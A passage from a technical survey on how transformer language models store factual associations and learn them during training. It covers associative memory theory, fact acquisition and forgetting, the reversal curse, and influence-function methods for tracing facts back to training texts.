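Shared storage is also what theory predicts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, start from a single matrix that has to map each input vector $e_x$ to the vector $u_{y(x)}$ of its answer. They construct it as a sum of outer products:

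$$W = \sum_x e_x^\top u_{y(x)}, \qquad e_{x'}W = \sum_x (e_{x'}\cdot e_x)\,u_{y(x)} .$$

For a stored input, the matching term is large, and the noise from the other terms is small enough that the right answer still gets the highest score. One step of gradient descent on a simple loss produces exactly this matrix, and forward pass shift adds one more term of the same form.

If the input vectors are perpendicular, a matrix of width $d$ can store only $d$ input-answer pairs. Nichani and colleagues prove that random vectors, which overlap slightly, allow about $d^2$ pairs apart from logarithmic factors, provided that each input has a different answer. For a width of 1,000, that is on the order of a million pairs instead of a thousand. Each pair is stored as an outer product that generally changes every entry of the matrix, so all the pairs share the same weights. It therefore makes little sense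 to ask which individual weights hold a particular pair, even though the matrix as a whole stores it.

They then extend this to factual recall. A one-layer Transformer is given a sequence with a subject and a relation hidden among irrelevant tokens, and has to output the matching answer at the end. They prove that two arrangements of the weights each solve the task perfectly.

In the first, the value and output matrices of attention do all the storing. Each subject adds to the score of every answer connected with it, each relation does the same, and the right answer gets support from both. Suppose the model knows the city and the opening year of two landmarks:

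| Answer | From "Louvre" | From "city" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rome | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1793 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This model splits the fact that the Louvre is in Paris between two associations, one linking the Louvre to Paris and the other linking "city" to Paris. The second also helps the model recall where the Eiffel Tower is, so deleting it to remove the Louvre fact would also damage the Eiffel Tower fact. Chang and colleagues saw the same kind of side effect when they tested deleting memorised passages from far larger models.

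In the second arrangement, attention only collects the subject and the relation and passes their sum to the MLP, which maps each combination to its answer. Both models can answer every question correctly, so you couldn't tell from their answers alone which arrangement they use. But if you switched off the MLP, only the first model would still answer correctly.

In both arrangements, the number of parameters needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts stored. Nichani and colleagues also trained small models on 1,024 facts (32 subjects with 32 relations each). Models with fewer MLP parameters and more attention parameters still reached nearly perfect accuracy, as long as attention was large enough to pick out the relevant tokens. Across many model shapes, the number of facts a model could learn depended on its total parameter count, which suggests that trained models use both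 kinds of layer at once.

These results show what is possible in a one-layer model with an artificial task. The experiments measured how much the trained models could learn, not where they stored each fact. Nichani and colleagues leave open whether one can tell which facts larger models store in attention and which in the MLPs. But their proofs show that one cannot infer from the architecture alone that the MLPs must store the facts, and a map of where GPT-2 XL stores facts need not hold for another model that knows the same facts.

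### What "stored in" can mean

A small invented model shows why the usual tests give such different impressions. It has three layers and two possible answers, an old one and a new one. Layers A and B each add 3 to the old answer's score, and layer C adds nothing to it. The new answer has a score of 2 from elsewhere, so the old answer wins 6 to 2. We can remove a layer's contribution, or edit the layer so that it also adds 5 to the new answer's score.

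| | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the old answer | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Scores after removing the contribution (old, new) | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 6, 2 |
| Scores after the edit (old, new) | 6, 7 | 6, 7 | 6, 7 |

After removing any one of the three layers, the model still gives the old answer, and after editing any one, it gives the new answer. Its choice of answer is therefore the same for all three layers in each test, even though only A and B supply the old answer. The scores show the difference, as does removing A and B together, which leaves the old answer with a score of 0 and the new one with a score of 2.

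In one sense, a fact is "stored in" a component if changing that component is enough to change the answer. Editing experiments test this condition, which is very weak. ROME met it at nearly every layer that Hase and colleagues tried in GPT-J. The condition is useful to someone who wants to correct an output, but meeting it reveals little about where the old fact was stored.

A stronger claim is that a component is necessary for recall. This claim has to be about sets of components, because when several hold copies of the same information, the model can do without any one of them. It also requires tests on several phrasings and on other facts. A component can be necessary without storing the fact, as when an attention head only carries the answer to the end of the prompt.

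Interpretability methods sometimes single out places that are neither necessary for a model's old answer nor sufficient to produce a new one. For example, the model may still give the old answer without a layer that has a long error vector, and a single small step at that layer may not produce the new answer.

The difference between the two senses matters when deleting private or copyrighted text, because overriding the output is enough to pass a test on the original prompt but may leave a copy that another prompt can reach. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* compares methods for removing memorised noise and backdoors, and finds that most earlier ones trade speed against effectiveness. Its best method, BalancedSubnet, is one of five new ones based on unlearning, which changes a trained model to remove the effect of particular data. A good score on such a comparison shows that the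 model no longer produces the text under the tested conditions. Showing that the text is gone from the weights would also require trying other prompts and checking whether a little further training brings it back.

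## How updates add up over a training run

Training a language model takes many thousands of gradient steps, and each step changes the inputs and errors of the next one. With plain gradient descent, the final weights are still the starting weights plus a sum of outer products, but the sum explains little unless we know what its terms have in common. Theory can identify this for the first few steps, before the layers have had much influence on one another. For later stages, most of the evidence comes from checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

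### Word statistics in the first steps

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives what a Transformer's weights look like early in training. If all weights start at zero, the model gives every word the same probability, so we know the first errors before training begins.

In their model, the vector for each word has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which makes it "one-hot". Suppose word $i$ comes before word $j$ in the text. The input to the output matrix $D$ is then the one-hot vector for $i$, so the outer product changes only row $i$ of $D$. The step raises entry $j$ of that row and lowers the others slightly. Averaging over the whole text shows that the first step adds $\eta$ times the matrix

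$$B_{ij} = P(i)\,P(j\mid i) - \frac{P(i)}{|V|},$$

where $P(i)$ is the share of positions with word $i$, $P(j\mid i)$ is how often $j$ follows it, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. This is the bigram matrix, a bigram being a pair of neighbouring words.

A corpus of two sentences, "the cat slept" and "the dog slept", has four pairs of adjacent words. "The" comes first in half of them, and "cat" and "dog" each come first in a quarter.

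| Current word | Next: the | Next: cat | Next: dog | Next: slept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| cat | −0.0625 | −0.0625 | −0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| dog | −0.0625 | −0.0625 | −0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| slept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positive entries are exactly the pairs that occur in the corpus.

The value matrices of attention get no gradient in the first step because the error has to pass back through $D$, which is still zero. They start to change in the second step, and the attention scores in the third. By then two more statistics matter. The context statistic measures how often one word appears anywhere before another. In the example, "the" always appears somewhere before "slept", though never directly before it. The interchangeability statistic, $B^\top B$, compares the columns of $B$ to find words that follow the same words. The columns for "cat" and "dog" are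 identical. In TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, the context statistic links "fish" to "pond" and "lake", and the interchangeability statistic links "happy" to "sad" and "excited".

Im and colleagues prove that each set of weights stays close to a combination of these statistics for a limited time. For the output matrix after $s$ steps, with texts of $T$ words and a model of $N$ layers, the result is

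$$\lVert D_s - s\eta B\rVert_F \le 3s^2\eta^2 \qquad\text{if}\qquad s \le \frac{1}{\eta}\min\!\left(\frac{5}{8\sqrt{T}},\,\frac{1}{12N}\right).$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The theorem also requires very small starting weights, at most $\sqrt{T}/4$ layers, and a learning rate of at least $1/T$.

### Beyond the guaranteed steps

Im and colleagues tested a three-layer model on texts of 200 words with a learning rate of 0.005, and for this setup the guarantee covers only five steps. Even within those steps, the bound can be loose. At five steps it allows an error of 0.0019, while the predicted matrix has size $0.025\,\lVert B\rVert_F$. If 2,000 word pairs were equally common, $\lVert B\rVert_F$ would be about 0.02, and the permitted error would be larger than the prediction.

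The experiments are therefore more convincing than the theorem. Im and colleagues trained the model on TinyStories for 100 epochs (passes through the data), or about 3,200 steps. They compared the learned and predicted weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices point in the same direction. The similarity never fell below 0.998. With a learning rate of 0.05, which is too high for the theorem to cover even one step, the similarity was at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen to 5.35 from 8.00, the value for guessing uniformly among 3,000 words.

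The first result is a bit less impressive than the number of epochs suggests, because 100 epochs at the lower learning rate move the weights about as far as ten at the higher one. The second result shows that the early statistics stay relevant for a long time but leave out a lot, since at a similarity of 0.7 the predicted direction accounts for only about half of the matrix's squared size.

Im and colleagues also removed the predicted component from each matrix of the model trained at the higher rate. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss from 5.35 to 8.29, slightly worse than uniform guessing. Removing it from one layer's value matrix raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53, while removing it from the attention scores never raised the loss above 5.36. This order matches the theory, in which the output matrix grows fastest and the attention scores slowest. But they don't report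 the effect of removing a different component of the same size, so the test doesn't show whether these directions matter more than others.

The theory's assumptions limit what we can learn from it about recall. The model has only attention layers, without the MLP layers that causal tracing links to facts. One-hot vectors never overlap, so the first step on one word doesn't change the rows for other words, whereas real models represent tens of thousands of tokens in far fewer dimensions. The derivation also assumes full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole dataset, but the experiments used batches of 2,048 texts. With Adam instead, the first step would keep little more than the signs of $B$.

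Im and colleagues found similar patterns in Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with MLP layers and public checkpoints. Its weights don't correspond directly to words, so they fed it single tokens and compared the relationships among the resulting vectors with those the theory predicts. Early in training, the agreement was strong for the token vectors in all layers, and for attention in all but the first. It then faded, starting in the lower layers. This fits the theory but doesn't confirm the derivation, because a model might show similar relationships if it had learned in some other way which words occur together.

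### Facts that arrive and fade

Recalling where a particular person was born takes more than the associations between common words, such as "fish" and "pond", that a model can learn early in training. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied how a model learns such specific information. They resumed ordinary training from checkpoints of OLMo, an open model, but occasionally replaced part of a batch with passages about invented people and events, such as a government of Mars under a leader called Zorgon. After every step, they measured the log probability of the right completion for sentences from a passage, paraphrases of those sentences, and questions that combined several of the passage's statements.

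The log probability of statements based on a passage jumped soon after the model trained on it, then gradually fell. When the passage was repeated every 100 steps, the gains accumulated. The jump was largest for exact sentences from the passage and smallest for statements that combined information from it.

After a single encounter with a passage, Adam's running average keeps applying part of the passage's gradient for dozens of steps, so the researchers looked for the peak effect within 50 steps of each encounter.

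A simple invented model shows why the spacing of encounters matters. Suppose each one adds 0.2 to the log probability, and the model keeps a fraction $r$ of its accumulated gain until the next. The peak then approaches

$$\frac{0.2}{1-r}.$$

With $r=0.9$ the limit is 2, which makes the right answer about 7.4 times as probable as at the start. With $r=0.5$ the limit is 0.4, which makes it about 1.5 times as probable. Further encounters at the same spacing would not raise it beyond that.

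In OLMo, the retained share of the gain fell by about the same amount each time the number of steps since the last encounter grew tenfold. Chang, Park and colleagues extended this line to the point where nothing would be left. They infer that a model will never learn a fact that comes up at longer intervals than this, however long training lasts, and they call this interval the learnability threshold. It might explain why models know little about obscure subjects. However, the threshold depends on the curve's shape beyond the range that was easy to measure. The researchers call the decline a power law, which would never reach zero, but the formula they fit is logarithmic and does reach zero. They acknowledge that the real threshold may differ from their estimate and will vary between facts.

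Rewording the passage at each encounter gave smaller jumps than repeating it exactly, but the gains were similar by step 2,000. In OLMo's mid-training checkpoint, forgetting was slower with rewording on all three kinds of test. In the late checkpoint, forgetting with rewording was no slower for paraphrases and was faster for combined statements, so the evidence for varied text is weaker than the overall conclusion suggests.

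The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model gained more from each encounter with a fact than the 1-billion-parameter one. But a checkpoint that had seen 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per encounter than one that had seen 170 billion. Longer training apparently taught OLMo more facts without helping it learn new ones any faster.

### The plateau before recall

By 170 billion tokens, OLMo may already have formed the mechanisms it needs for recall. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier stage in *How do language models learn facts?* by training small models from scratch on artificial biographies. Each invented person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The test biographies used sentence templates that the model had not seen for that person, so it couldn't succeed by remembering whole sentences.

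The models first learned how common each attribute value was overall. For example, they could predict how often Shanghai appeared as a birthplace, but not which people were born there. Their loss then plateaued for a long time before they began to learn about individuals. The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data.

Although the loss hardly moved, the attention patterns did. When the models were about to predict an attribute, they paid more and more attention to the person's name. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the plateau lasts until this route is in place, because the error also has to travel along it. In the notation used for attention heads earlier, the error that reaches position $j$ through the values is

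$$\sum_{i\ge j} a_{ij}\,\delta_i\,(W_VW_O)^\top .$$

If the last position gives the name 2% of its attention instead of 50%, the error signal that reaches the name through that attention is 25 times smaller, which leaves the MLP layers at the name's position with little to learn from. The attention scores also get little signal, because attending to the name doesn't reduce the loss until the MLPs have learned something useful about the person.

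To test their explanation, Zucchet and colleagues saved a reference model's attention patterns at various checkpoints, then trained new models from scratch with the saved patterns in place of their own. They call this attention patching, but it is unrelated to Katz and Wolf's method of the same name. New models given patterns from after the reference model's plateau had no plateau themselves. Patterns from very early in training, such as step 500, were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because they put more weight on words that indicate the type of attribute than on the person's name.

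This is strong evidence that attention holds learning back, but it doesn't isolate the backward pass, because better attention also brings information about the name forward to the prediction. Using the learned patterns only in the backward pass would separate the two effects, as the experiment on the LM head did. Zucchet and colleagues also consider another explanation, which could be true at the same time: a model may have to see several biographies of a person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that individual. The near-proportional growth of the plateau fits this explanation too.

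When some people appeared in the training text more often than others, the models learned to recall sooner, which shortened the plateau, but they then learned less about the rare people. Training on a small group first and then on everyone gave better results than a fixed mixture. This suggests that a recall circuit learned from a few people also works for others.

Fine-tuning these models on new people damaged what they knew about the old ones, mostly within the first few hundred steps. The attention patterns remained stable, so the models had probably not lost their way of looking up the facts. Zucchet and colleagues reproduced this in a small MLP without attention, which shows that interference among stored associations is enough to cause it. Mixing old biographies into the new data reduced the final damage but not the initial drop.

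### What a checkpoint misses

A forward pass at each checkpoint shows what the model can recall and how it recalls it. It can also show changes that the loss doesn't, such as the growing attention to names during the plateau. But if the model recalls a fact less well than it did at the previous checkpoint, forward passes alone don't show which of the training texts in between weakened its recall.

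Gradients can give an estimate. Let $g_q$ be the gradient of the loss on a test question, and let $\Delta\theta_s$ be the change that step $s$ makes to all the weights. For a small step,

$$\Delta L_q \approx g_q\cdot\Delta\theta_s = -\eta\, g_q\cdot g_s ,$$

where the last expression holds for plain gradient descent and $g_s$ is the gradient of the training batch. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the batch reduces the loss on the question. If they point in opposite directions, it increases the loss. This dot product is a measure of gradient alignment. For a single matrix and a single position in each text, it comes to

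$$(x_q\cdot x_s)\,(\delta_q\cdot\delta_s),$$

the overlap of the inputs times the overlap of the errors.

Suppose $\eta=0.1$. One batch contains the fact and has an alignment of 2 with the question, and the next 99 batches each have an alignment of −0.01. The first batch lowers the loss by 0.2. Each of the others raises it by 0.001, so together they undo about half of the gain. The loss at the second checkpoint would be about 0.1 lower than at the first, and comparing the two would not reveal that it had once been 0.2 lower. A model can gradually forget a fact this way even if no single text contradicts it. Chang, Park and colleagues did not trace the forgetting they saw to individual batches, so it is unknown whether it came from many small updates like these.

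The estimate requires recomputing $g_q$ during training because the weights change, so one gradient from the final model isn't enough for the whole run. We also can't tell from the estimate whether the loss fell because the model stored the fact better or because it got better at retrieving it. For example, during the plateau, a batch about one person might improve the model's attention to names in general, which would later help with facts about everyone else.

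### When a stored fact becomes usable

A model can reproduce a fact from its training text and still be unable to answer a question about it. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) showed this with the artificial biographies that Zucchet and colleagues adapted. A model trained on the biographies predicted the first token of the attributes in them with more than 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it could answer almost none about the other half. Varying the biographies during pretraining improved accuracy on these questions.

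*Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) proposes a framework for how a model's components turn a stored fact into an answer to a different question. A pretrained model fine-tuned on the fact that John Doe lives in Tokyo can often answer "Japanese" when asked what language people in John Doe's city speak. In this framework, informative components store the new fact as a change in their weights, upstream components query it, and downstream components process the result. Feng and colleagues argue that pretraining builds both the upstream and downstream components.

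They also found that models can learn facts in early and late layers, and that the two generalise differently. The order of the layers may explain why. Suppose a model is trained on the sentence "John Doe lives in Tokyo", and a middle layer maps cities to languages. If an early layer supplies "Tokyo" for John Doe, the middle layer can turn it into "Japanese". If a late layer supplies it, the model can still recall where John Doe lives, but the city arrives too late for the middle layer to use. A gradient step on the sentence changes both the early and late layers if both receive an error signal. Both changes help with the trained sentence, but only the early one helps with a question about John Doe's language, so success on the trained sentence doesn't show which change was responsible.

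*Dynamic Weight Grafting* separates such changes by copying selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original one. It finds two pathways for new facts. In one, the model adds the information while it processes the name, as in the enrichment account. In the other, it recalls the information at the last position. Either pathway is sometimes enough on its own, but in other cases the model needs both.

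Recall can depend on a model's earlier training as well as on where the fact is stored. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of Pythia-410M on the same invented capitals, always written as "The capital of X is Y". The two copies' recall of these facts was very different. Both had previously trained on another set of capitals, which one copy had seen only as statements and the other had seen in five forms, including questions and instructions.

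| Request for a new fact | Earlier training on statements only | Earlier training on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Neither copy had seen the last four forms. The first copy stayed at zero on the list form ("- Capital of X:") even after training four times as long on statements of the new facts. The earlier training helped even when its capitals were wrong, which suggests that it taught the model how to respond to requests rather than anything about capitals.

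Jang and colleagues traced the difference to the internal vector just before the answer. Replacing this vector in the list form with the one from the statement raised the first copy's accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. The reverse replacement lowered accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. A random vector of the same length did not restore any accuracy.

They then intervened during training instead. While the model trained on the usual statements, they shifted this vector towards the one that another form of request produces. They removed the shift before testing. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% when the model was trained without the shift and 10.0% when it was trained with a random one. The effect was less specific in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where a random shift raised accuracy from 48.2% to 72.2% and the targeted shift raised it to 99.3%.

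Under the overlap rule, a training step affects another prompt to the degree that the prompt and the training text produce similar vectors. This can explain the results, although Jang and colleagues don't present them that way. The two copies trained on identical text, but it affected them differently because earlier training had changed which requests produce similar vectors inside the model. A gradient therefore can't be interpreted from its training text alone.

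These models are small and learn artificial facts, whereas natural text repeats facts in many more forms. Theory supports the same conclusion for one-layer models. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves that fine-tuning can make facts retrievable even when they are absent from the fine-tuning data, provided the data covers enough of the relations and templates through which the model first learned them. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) studies the question through the forward pass. It distinguishes active facts, which support inferences about new facts, from inert ones, which the model can only recall. To predict whether facts would be active, it was more useful to know how well a linear map could read their relation before fine-tuning than whether the model could recall it.

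### The reversal curse

A model that has learned "Tom is the parent of John" may be unable to complete "John is the child of". This failure, known as the reversal curse, affects the model's memory more than its reasoning, since strong models can often work out the reverse when the original sentence is in the prompt.

Tracing how a model recalls facts offers little help here. Meng and colleagues and Geva and colleagues traced only facts that the model completes correctly, so their experiments would exclude a failed reverse question. A forward pass on such a question might show that "Tom" is missing from the internal vectors, but it would also be missing in a model that had never read the sentence.

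*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) looks for the cause of the reversal curse in the training updates. Its simplest model has one weight matrix $\Theta$ and scores $b$ as the next token after $a$ by computing $a\,\Theta\,b^\top$. With one-hot vectors, this score is the entry of $\Theta$ in row $a$ and column $b$. Training on "$a\,b$" raises that entry but does not change the entry in row $b$ and column $a$, which is the score for $a$ after $b$.

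The overlap of gradients shows what happens when the vectors are not one-hot. Suppose they are random, have length one, and average out to roughly zero under the model's predictions. The forward input is $a$ with an error close to $-b$, and the reverse input is $b$ with an error close to $-a$. The alignment is then about

$$(a\cdot b)\,(b\cdot a) = (a\cdot b)^2 .$$

For random vectors with 1,000 dimensions, this averages 0.001, compared with about 1 for another step on the same sentence. Training in one direction helps the other direction about a thousandth as much as it helps the same direction.

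This calculation covers one step, whereas Zhu and colleagues prove a result for the whole run. For any small $\epsilon$, if the vectors have enough dimensions, then with high probability

$$\frac{L^{\text{reverse}}_t}{L^{\text{reverse}}_0} \ge \left(\frac{L_t}{L_0}\right)^{\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$, when the training loss has fallen to a thousandth of its starting value, the reverse loss is still at least 93% of its starting value. Although the training data in this theorem include many other pairs in both directions, the model doesn't learn the general rule that the order can be reversed, because each pair gets its own nearly separate part of the matrix.

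If misaligned gradients cause the reversal curse, a model whose gradients align better should have a weaker one. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, and that have a much weaker reversal curse. When training hides $A$ in "$A$ is $B$", the model has to predict $A$ from a $B$ on its right. The reverse question asks for $A$ with $B$ on its left, which isn't quite the same task.

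In Jeon and colleagues' one-layer model, $B$ contributes $\alpha\,Y_{AB}$ to the score of $A$, where $\alpha$ is the attention to $B$ and $Y_{AB}$ is the stored link from $B$ to $A$. Only $\alpha$ depends on position. If $\alpha$ is 0.4 in the original order and 0.3 in the reverse, a training step that raises $Y_{AB}$ by 0.1 raises $B$'s contribution by 0.04 in the original order and 0.03 in the reverse. Jeon and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the part of a gradient step that changes these stored links also lowers the reverse loss. Training a left-to-right model on "$A$ is $B$" instead strengthens the link from $A$ to $B$, which the model doesn't use to answer the reverse question.

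This argument is weaker on attention. The shared link would be useless if the model stopped attending to $B$ when the order changed. Jeon and colleagues prove that the attention scores in the two orders are positively correlated on average, but only under an assumption about how queries and keys vary that they call an idealisation. Their experiments partly make up for this. Changing how one-layer models encode position altered how much training in one order helped with the other, as predicted. They also found patterns consistent with the theory in the large masked models LLaDA and Dream, though observing patterns gives weaker evidence than changing the training.

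Gradient alignment thus explains well why simple left-to-right models don't automatically learn the reverse of a fact. But the results depend on shallow networks, so applying the explanation to large models takes some care. Zhu and colleagues also show that a one-layer model trained on "$A$ leads to $B$" and "$B$ leads to $C$" struggles to conclude directly that $A$ leads to $C$. Yet the pretrained models that Feng and colleagues studied could get from John Doe to Tokyo to Japanese, presumably because their layers can chain the two associations. Chaining doesn't help with the reversal curse unless some layer already links John to Tom. The theory also doesn't rule out that a deep model could learn to store a fact in both directions when trained on it. Researchers could test this by measuring the alignment between forward and reverse gradients throughout the training of a large left-to-right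 model, then checking whether increasing the alignment improves the reverse answers.

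## Testing explanations of learning by changing the training text

The alignment of two sentences' gradients predicts how a training step on one changes the loss on the other. In training data attribution, researchers can use this alignment in reverse, starting from a fact that a finished model recalls and looking for the training texts it learned that fact from. The results are claims about what the model would have learned from different text, so testing them requires changing the text and training again.

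### From gradient products to influence functions

The simplest score for a training text is its gradient alignment with the question, $g_q\cdot g_m$, where $g_q$ is the gradient of the loss on the question and $g_m$ is the gradient of the loss on the text. TracIn, a method from 2020, sums these products over several checkpoints to roughly estimate the text's effect over the training run.

The tally ignores what later training does to each change. Take a model with a single weight, and let $H$ be the curvature of the training loss, which is the rate at which the slope changes as the weight moves. If one text displaces the weight, every later step multiplies the displacement by $1-\eta H$, because the other texts pull the weight back. With $\eta=0.1$ and $H=2$, the factor is 0.8, and after ten steps only 11% of the displacement remains. But if the model sees the text at every step, the displacements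 accumulate, and their total per unit of gradient approaches

$$\eta\,(1+0.8+0.8^2+\dots) = \frac{0.1}{0.2} = 0.5 = \frac{1}{H}.$$

Dividing by the curvature therefore accounts for the pull of the other texts. With many weights, $H$ becomes the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing one of $n$ texts then changes the question's loss by about

$$\Delta L_q \approx \frac{1}{n}\,g_q\,H^{-1}g_m^\top .$$

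This is the influence function, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to deep learning in 2017. A positive value means the text helped, since the loss would be higher without it.

Including the inverse Hessian can reverse a ranking. Suppose the question's gradient is $(1,1)$, text A's is $(2,0)$, text B's is $(0,1)$, and the Hessian is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.5. The dot product with the question's gradient is 2 for A and 1 for B. With the inverse Hessian included, the values are 0.5 for A and 2 for B. A's value falls because the other texts strongly constrain the first weight, so they would make up for most of A's contribution if it were removed.

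The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, with positive curvature in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate both assumptions, because training stops before it converges and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The usual remedies make the calculation possible but change what it measures. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) summarises a 2022 result by Bae and colleagues, who showed that practical influence functions can measure something other than the effect of retraining without the text. Roughly, they estimate how the finished model would change if the text were weighted differently in training and the model were kept close to its current state.

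### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian of a language model is far too large to compute. For a single MLP matrix of GPT-2 medium, which has 4.2 million weights, the Hessian would have about 18 trillion entries.

Grosse and colleagues brought influence functions to large language models in 2023 with an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately and builds the layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, $A$ for how the inputs vary together and $S$ for how the backward error vectors do. For the same GPT-2 matrix, these two have about 18 million entries. If each text contributes one token position, the corrected product becomes

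$$(x_q A^{-1} x_m^\top)\,(\delta_q S^{-1}\delta_m^\top).$$

This is the overlap of the inputs times the overlap of the errors, as before, but with less weight on directions that are strong in all text. The matrix $A$ plays the same role as $C$ in ROME. The approximation treats inputs and errors as if they varied independently, and it ignores interactions between layers. A further pass over the data can correct the strength of each direction, but Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from this step and left it out.

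Searching the training text also takes a lot of compute, because it requires a separate gradient for every candidate. Grosse and colleagues used only some of the layers and searched a small part of the pretraining data for a small number of queries.

### Texts that state a fact and texts that influence it

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all of the about 365 million passages in the pretraining corpus of a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, TrackStar, divides each passage's gradient by the optimiser's running estimate of each weight's typical gradient size, then compresses the result to 65,536 numbers. It then applies an approximate curvature correction and scales every gradient to length one, so that long passages with large gradients don't rank first for every question.

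They used 5,415 factual prompts and checked whether any of the ten highest-ranked passages supported the fact. They also calculated a "tail-patch" score by training the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measuring how much the probability of the right answer rose. For comparison, they used BM25, a search formula that counts shared words, and Gecko, a model that compares texts by meaning. Neither uses the language model's gradients.

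| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| Gradient product, without curvature correction or scaling to length one | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| Gradient product, scaled to length one | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

Word matching was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability more than twice as much. In a smaller search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state the fact raised that probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's choices.

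Many of the influential passages supported the answer indirectly. For a question about a man's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam, which makes "Dutch" a good guess. For a question about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a professor also named Alemayehu, and the model correctly answered "Addis Ababa". Other passages were noise, such as a page that repeated "only available in English" many times. The gap narrowed but did not close as models grew and trained on more text.

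The gap may be smaller than the comparison suggests, for two reasons. First, TrackStar selects sentences from 19.6 million candidates for their expected effect on the answer, whereas only about 2.5 sentences state each fact, and those weren't selected for their effect. Second, the tail-patch score measures what the finished model would learn from seeing a passage again. If the model learned the fact from that passage early in training, it may have nothing left to learn from it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues suggest that this saturation explains why fewer of the top passages stated the fact when the fact was very common.

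Still, the results make it hard to argue that a model learns a fact from one document. The model can arrive at "Dutch" from a sentence about the man's language, from his birthplace, from other people with similar names, or from how often "Dutch" is the answer to such questions. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Christoph and colleagues in which models recalled some facts even though the researchers found no training text that mentioned both entities.

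Removing one text at a time can also fail to show where a model learned a repeated fact. Suppose three articles state a fact and any one of them is enough for the model to learn it. Removing one article changes nothing, so each has a measured influence of zero, yet removing all three would remove the fact. A claim about where a model learned a well-documented fact therefore has to be about a set of texts. The same problem arises in tests that switch off one of several backup components.

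### Why the right text can have a small gradient

Some of the mismatch comes from the gradients themselves. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trace it to the vanishing gradient of confident predictions. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla(-\ln p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

The expression on the right uses the negative log-odds, whose gradient, unlike that of the usual loss, doesn't shrink as the model becomes more confident. Suppose a training passage contains "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", and the finished model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.99. The usual loss multiplies that token's gradient by 0.01. It multiplies the gradient of an unrelated name with a probability of 0.2 by 0.8, a factor eighty times as large. When the gradients are averaged over the whole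 passage, "Warsaw" contributes very little, even though it is the one token that states the fact.

To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as functions that always return the same value, so they knew which documents taught each fact. In one setting with 50 documents per fact and as many distracting ones, plain gradient products recovered 1% of the right documents. Switching to log-odds alone raised this to 35%, and keeping only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, without log-odds, raised it to 30%. With both changes, the method recovered all the right documents.

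A document can state a fact without having caused the model to learn it, so they also ran a removal test on an existing fact-tracing benchmark. They removed the highest-ranked texts, retrained with eight seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training), and measured the drop in factual accuracy. When they removed the most texts, the changes increased the drop from 7% to 23% for plain gradient products and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC.

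A possible reason is that the finished model's gradient measures what one more training step on the text would do, not what earlier steps on it contributed. Dropping the factor $1-p$ may partly correct for this. If so, no single gradient score would be best for predicting both the effect of another step and the effect of removing the text from training.

### What an explanation of learning has to predict

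A faithful explanation of learning has to predict the results of interventions on training. Someone who claims that a text taught the model a fact should be able to predict how the training step on that text changed the model, and what the finished model would be like if the text had been left out. They should also specify whether the prediction is for this one training run or for any run on the same data. If it is for any run, it should hold for runs with different seeds.

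These tests get harder in that order, and the models get smaller. The tail-patch experiment measured single steps on a model with 8 billion parameters. Removal tests include fine-tuning a model with 2 billion parameters and pretraining one the size of GPT-2 medium. Experiments that change pretraining text and compare several seeds have used models with 86 to 152 million parameters.

### Predicting the effect of one step

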